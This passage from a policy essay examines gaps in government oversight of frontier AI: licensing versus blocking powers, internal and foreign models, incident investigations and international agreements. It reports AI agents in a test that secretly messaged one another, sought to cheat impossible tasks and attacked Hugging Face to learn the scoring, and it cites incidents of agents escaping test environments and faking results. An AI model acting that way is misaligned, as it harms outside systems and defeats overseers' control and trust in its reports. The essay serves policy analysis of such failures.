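Unlike voluntary arrangements, licensing does not let a careless company opt out. It would also spare a careful company from having to slow down alone. Because officials would have to examine every covered model before release, they could compare models while they still had time to act.

These benefits depend on tests that can tell safe models from dangerous ones, and McKernon and colleagues thought these tests were too immature to support licences. An official who had to approve or refuse every model based on the results would sometimes be guessing, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

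A power to block relies less on tests, since officials need good evidence only about the model they want to stop. Anthropic supports such a power even though it objected to the order against Fable 5. It wants "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner, a critic of the administration, wants much the same. Under such a law, Commerce would have had to give its reasons for the Fable 5 order, and Anthropic could have asked a court to examine its claim that other models had the same capabilities.

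Congress would probably have to pass a new law to create either a general power to block releases or a licensing requirement. Courts might also have to decide how far the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits the government's control over models and what they produce.

For now, a power to block models is the better choice, provided that large developers must notify officials of their strongest models and let them run the same tests on each. Without that duty, officials could block only the models they knew about. Companies should notify officials before using a model internally, because a rule that begins at release would have come too late for the model that attacked Hugging Face.

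## Capabilities that no overseer covers

Internal models like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July are one gap in today's laws and agreements. The same rules also fail to cover some capabilities because the developer is abroad, and others because no single company has built the whole system.

### A test of coverage

Four questions help to show how well public bodies cover a capability:

1. Does any public body know that the capability exists?
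2. Can that body compare it with what other developers' models can do?
3. Does the body count it in an estimate of total risk?
4. Can the body act on it, for example by requiring a safeguard or stopping a release?

An overseer can meet one of the test's criteria without meeting the others. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models but had no power to recall it. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 without publishing any comparison with rival models. The test leaves out private groups such as METR, which can examine a company's internal models only while the company agrees.

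### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the attack as an internal research prototype. California officials might have learned about the prototype from the summaries that large developers send the state about risks from internal use. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, so a prototype that nobody had assessed would not appear in them.

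European officials may not have learned much either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the EU AI Act's duties to test models and report incidents begin only when a developer places a model on the market.

Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of misuse by the public because few people can use it, but it does not prevent an agent from causing harm without being asked to. The prototype reached another company's systems although OpenAI had never released it. Unreleased models also led to the discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

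### AI that helps build its successors

A developer can use its strongest internal model to build the next one. DiMolfetta reported that a disclosure rule proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation in October 2026 would give the federal government a closer look at this work. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The state reporting laws do not directly require developers to report AI's role in building new models.

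If AI helped a company produce a better internal model every six weeks, a summary sent every three months would cover about two generations of models. The company might have replaced the older one before officials read about it.

Disclosure would help officials understand what is happening, but comparing companies would still be hard. One developer might report that AI writes 95% of its code, and another 60%. If AI does routine programming at the first company and designs experiments at the second, the second may be speeding up more. A better measure might be how long each company takes to achieve a gain of a given size, with and without AI's help. Companies would have to agree on how to estimate that, and the estimate without AI would involve a lot of guesswork.

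Even a reliable disclosure would not let officials slow the work down. Amodei's proposed waiting period would, but Congress has not passed it.

### Developers beyond a law's reach

Officials can learn about open-weight models more easily, because they can test the published weights even if they have no legal power over the developer.

A Chinese company's internal model is the hardest case for American and European officials. They can restrict trade with the company but have no legal power over it, and they may have to rely on intelligence agencies to learn what it has built. Officials do have legal power over an American company, although they may not know what its internal model can do, and they can find out what a Chinese open-weight model does even though they have little power over its developer.

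Goemans and colleagues argue that oversight focused on individual models depends largely on closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones. When that lead is a few months, a rule that applies only to closed models gives temporary protection.

### Systems built on other companies' models

A company can build a powerful hacking system without training a model, by adding tools and instructions to someone else's model or having many copies of it work together. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer by the amount of training it has done, so their frontier AI laws don't cover a company that only builds systems on other developers' models.

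Goemans and colleagues describe a case of misuse from autumn 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Building such a system takes expertise and some computing power, but far less money than training a frontier model. Once people know how to build one, the method can spread freely even if the underlying model stays private.

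A model's developer may notice suspicious requests and close a customer's account, but it can't see the whole system the customer has built. If the customer uses models from several companies, each company sees only part of the work. A public body will usually learn about the system only if somebody reports it.

A rule for every product built on a frontier model would cover thousands of harmless ones. Goemans and colleagues accept that most such systems do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. A narrower rule could apply when a system does much better than its underlying model on a dangerous task, but somebody would have to test the system to know whether the rule applied.

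Models that keep learning during use would be harder to oversee. Developers mostly release models whose parameters stay fixed, partly because learning new tasks can make a model worse at old ones. If that changed, two customers could start with the same model and a month later have quite different ones, neither of which would match the model that officials had tested.

### Agents that affect one another

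Agents from different organisations can also cause harm together even when each does what its owner wants. Suppose ten investment firms each use an agent to trade the same share. The first agent sells when the price has fallen by 1%, the second at 2%, and so on up to 10%. If each sale lowers the price by another percentage point, an initial fall of 1% makes all ten agents sell, and the price ends up 11% lower.

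Goemans and colleagues call this kind of chain reaction a cascading failure. A test of one agent would not predict it.

Financial regulators already watch for chain reactions, and stock exchanges can halt trading. Most other industries have nothing similar for AI agents. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached milestones together that they could not have reached separately, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

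All of those agents belonged to OpenAI, so one company held most of the records. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised similar message boards. If agents from several companies used the same board, an investigator would need records from all of them.

### The total that nobody has to estimate

Several bodies could in principle estimate the combined risk from all developers, but none has a published duty to do so.

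The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest view. Bengio and colleagues had guidance from more than 100 experts, including some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report is organised by type of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and makes no policy recommendations. Its first two editions appeared 13 months apart, while a capability comparable to Mythos 5's became available for download in about five months. A separate United Nations scientific panel on AI considers a wider range of effects.

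The EU's AI Office has more power than either. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that poses a serious risk across the EU, but these alerts, like the Act's duties, concern one model at a time. In the United States, Clayton's task force could estimate the combined risk from all developers, but it could also improve its relationship with them without doing so.

Officials could start by counting the models that can carry out a particular attack, which would avoid the objection that a single figure for total risk would be mostly guesswork. Suppose that in January two models could complete a certain attack on a hospital network, and neither had public weights. By June nine could do so, and anyone could download four of them. Officials would then know that hospitals needed better defences, even without knowing the chance of an attack.

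Governments have assigned similar work before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of existing regulators look for risks to the financial system as a whole.

| Case | Does a public body know? | Can it compare? | Does it count the risk in a total? | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside companies | Partly, from developers' own summaries | Rarely | No | Mainly after a developer breaks a rule or causes harm |
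| AI that helps build its successors | Mostly what companies choose to disclose | No | No | No specific power to slow the work |
| Open-weight models | Yes, after release | Yes | No | Can restrict hosting, but not recall copies |
| Foreign companies' internal models | Very little | No | No | Trade restrictions |
| Systems built on others' models | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Little, though the model's developer can close accounts |
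| Agents from different organisations | In a few industries, such as finance | Rarely | No | In those industries |
| Total risk across developers | No | No | No | No body has the task |

### The cryptography announcement

Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

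Neither company cites a legal duty to report the findings, and no published rule clearly required it. A mathematical discovery does not necessarily count as an incident under California's law, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The federal review of new models is voluntary, and the EU's duties on incidents would not normally apply to unreleased models. The federal framework agreed in August is still secret, so the companies may have made a confidential promise to the government to report such findings.

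The companies had practical reasons to disclose what they found. They depend on this cryptography too, and both have brought forward the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027. A company that wanted to sell the discovery to an intelligence agency would have had a reason to keep it secret. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could as well, and officials have no reliable way to know whether one already has.

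Once the companies had reported, the government was fairly well informed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a statement by three US agencies that "multiple AI companies" had disclosed discoveries, so officials had more than one account to compare. The government has not published an estimate of how many other developers are close to the same results.

The US government could also act, though mainly by strengthening defences. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

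Outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Keeping the methods secret protects people who still use the weaker systems. The date each company told the government seems much less useful to an attacker, and publishing it later would let others judge how well voluntary reporting worked.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

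In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Many had received impossible tasks without knowing it, and they began to look for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

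Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| Who investigated | On what authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It ran the systems under attack | It could see only its own side |
| OpenAI, with advisers including CrowdStrike | It ran the agents | It was investigating itself |
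| METR and Redwood Research | An agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information |
| Alabama's attorney general | A subpoena | The inquiry concerned one company |
| California's attorney general | A subpoena, followed by a lawsuit | The state says OpenAI did not cooperate |

California's frontier AI law played little part. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Mission Local). OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

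Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the attack, and note that it told the EU's AI Office. They warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. The Hugging Face case may have been clearer because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Duties that begin when a model reaches the market would be harder to apply to an attack by the research prototype alone.

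The Next Web reports that, in a later case, OpenAI filed an EU incident report after its agents took over a German wiki. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm. Nobody had demonstrated measurable harm to the wiki, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any.

METR and Redwood had the best access of the outside investigators, but only on OpenAI's terms. They could not run the research prototype, and their agreement excluded any assessment of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would want to know both before letting similar tests resume.

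Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

State attorneys general can demand information, but they have had to use general consumer and business laws. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, after 15 states had jointly called on OpenAI to be transparent. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

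California says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's claim that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has been open and that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has settled the dispute.

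OpenAI is probably right that the problem extends beyond its own agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. Some agents broke out of test environments and others faked results. Although this does little to defend OpenAI's own conduct, it is a good reason for one investigator to examine every developer's incidents. Otherwise, a shared cause could look like a series of unrelated mistakes.

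METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggests giving investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has, and requiring it by law for sufficiently serious incidents. The NTSB investigates plane crashes whichever airline was involved. It can't fine anyone, so companies have less reason to treat it as an opponent. An AI investigator would need to work faster, because a developer may replace or delete a model within months.

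### Oversight across borders

In November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the EU and others set up an international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The members share research methods and have tested models together, which makes their results easier to compare. The network can't demand a model from a developer or stop a release, and each member has only the powers its own government gives it.

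Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists France, Canada and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

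The promise to share alerts could help governments learn about dangers sooner, but it leaves out two of the largest American developers and every Chinese one. It is also unclear whether a discovery counts as an incident. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed by the time they announced the cryptographic weaknesses, yet their joint statement mentions reporting only to the US government. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the findings from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A country with weaker ties to the United States might have had to wait for the public announcement.

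On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can bring governments together and press them to act, but he cannot make them agree or give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory. A treaty could give inspectors that right in the countries that joined it. One year is very little time to negotiate inspections of such secret work, so a common system for reporting incidents is a more realistic first goal.

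### The case for leaving some gaps

A body that knew what every model could do and had the power to stop any of them might make mistakes, leak secrets or abuse its position. Some gaps in its knowledge or power would limit the damage.

If every country relied on the same overseer, its mistakes would affect all of them. Suppose each overseer misses 20% of dangerous models. Two overseers with independent methods would both miss only 4%, but two that used the same tests might both miss 20%. This is a good argument for having more than one overseer, and therefore for more oversight.

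Leaks are harder to deal with, because more overseers mean more places to steal from. If each overseer independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, five overseers have a 9.6% chance of at least one leak. Governments can reduce the harm by giving each body only the information it needs. For example, many officials could know that a model can break a certain kind of encryption, while very few would need to know how.

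The danger of abuse is clearest at the NSA, which breaks foreign codes, protects American networks, and decides which models qualify for the federal review. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Chris Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about the cryptographic weaknesses and kept them secret so that it could use them. He has no evidence that it did, but he points out that only people with access to classified information can say.

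The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal the software flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions.

Secrecy caused problems in this case even if the NSA did nothing wrong. Soghoian describes experts and executives filling the silence with their own accounts. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush replacements and break important systems.

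These are strong reasons to divide the work. One body could test models, another could investigate incidents, and a third could decide whether to block a release. A court could review that decision. An agency that gains from keeping a flaw secret should not decide alone whether to reveal it.

They are weaker reasons to leave officials ignorant. The June order against Anthropic's models shows that a government can intervene drastically without a dedicated law, and it is more likely to make a mistake if it knows little about the market.

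Some gaps in oversight protect people who pose little danger. Most university researchers and small companies should not have to report every experiment, and a government that monitored all uses of AI would learn a great deal about ordinary people's lives. Lawmakers can leave those people alone and still require the largest developers to report what their internal models can do.
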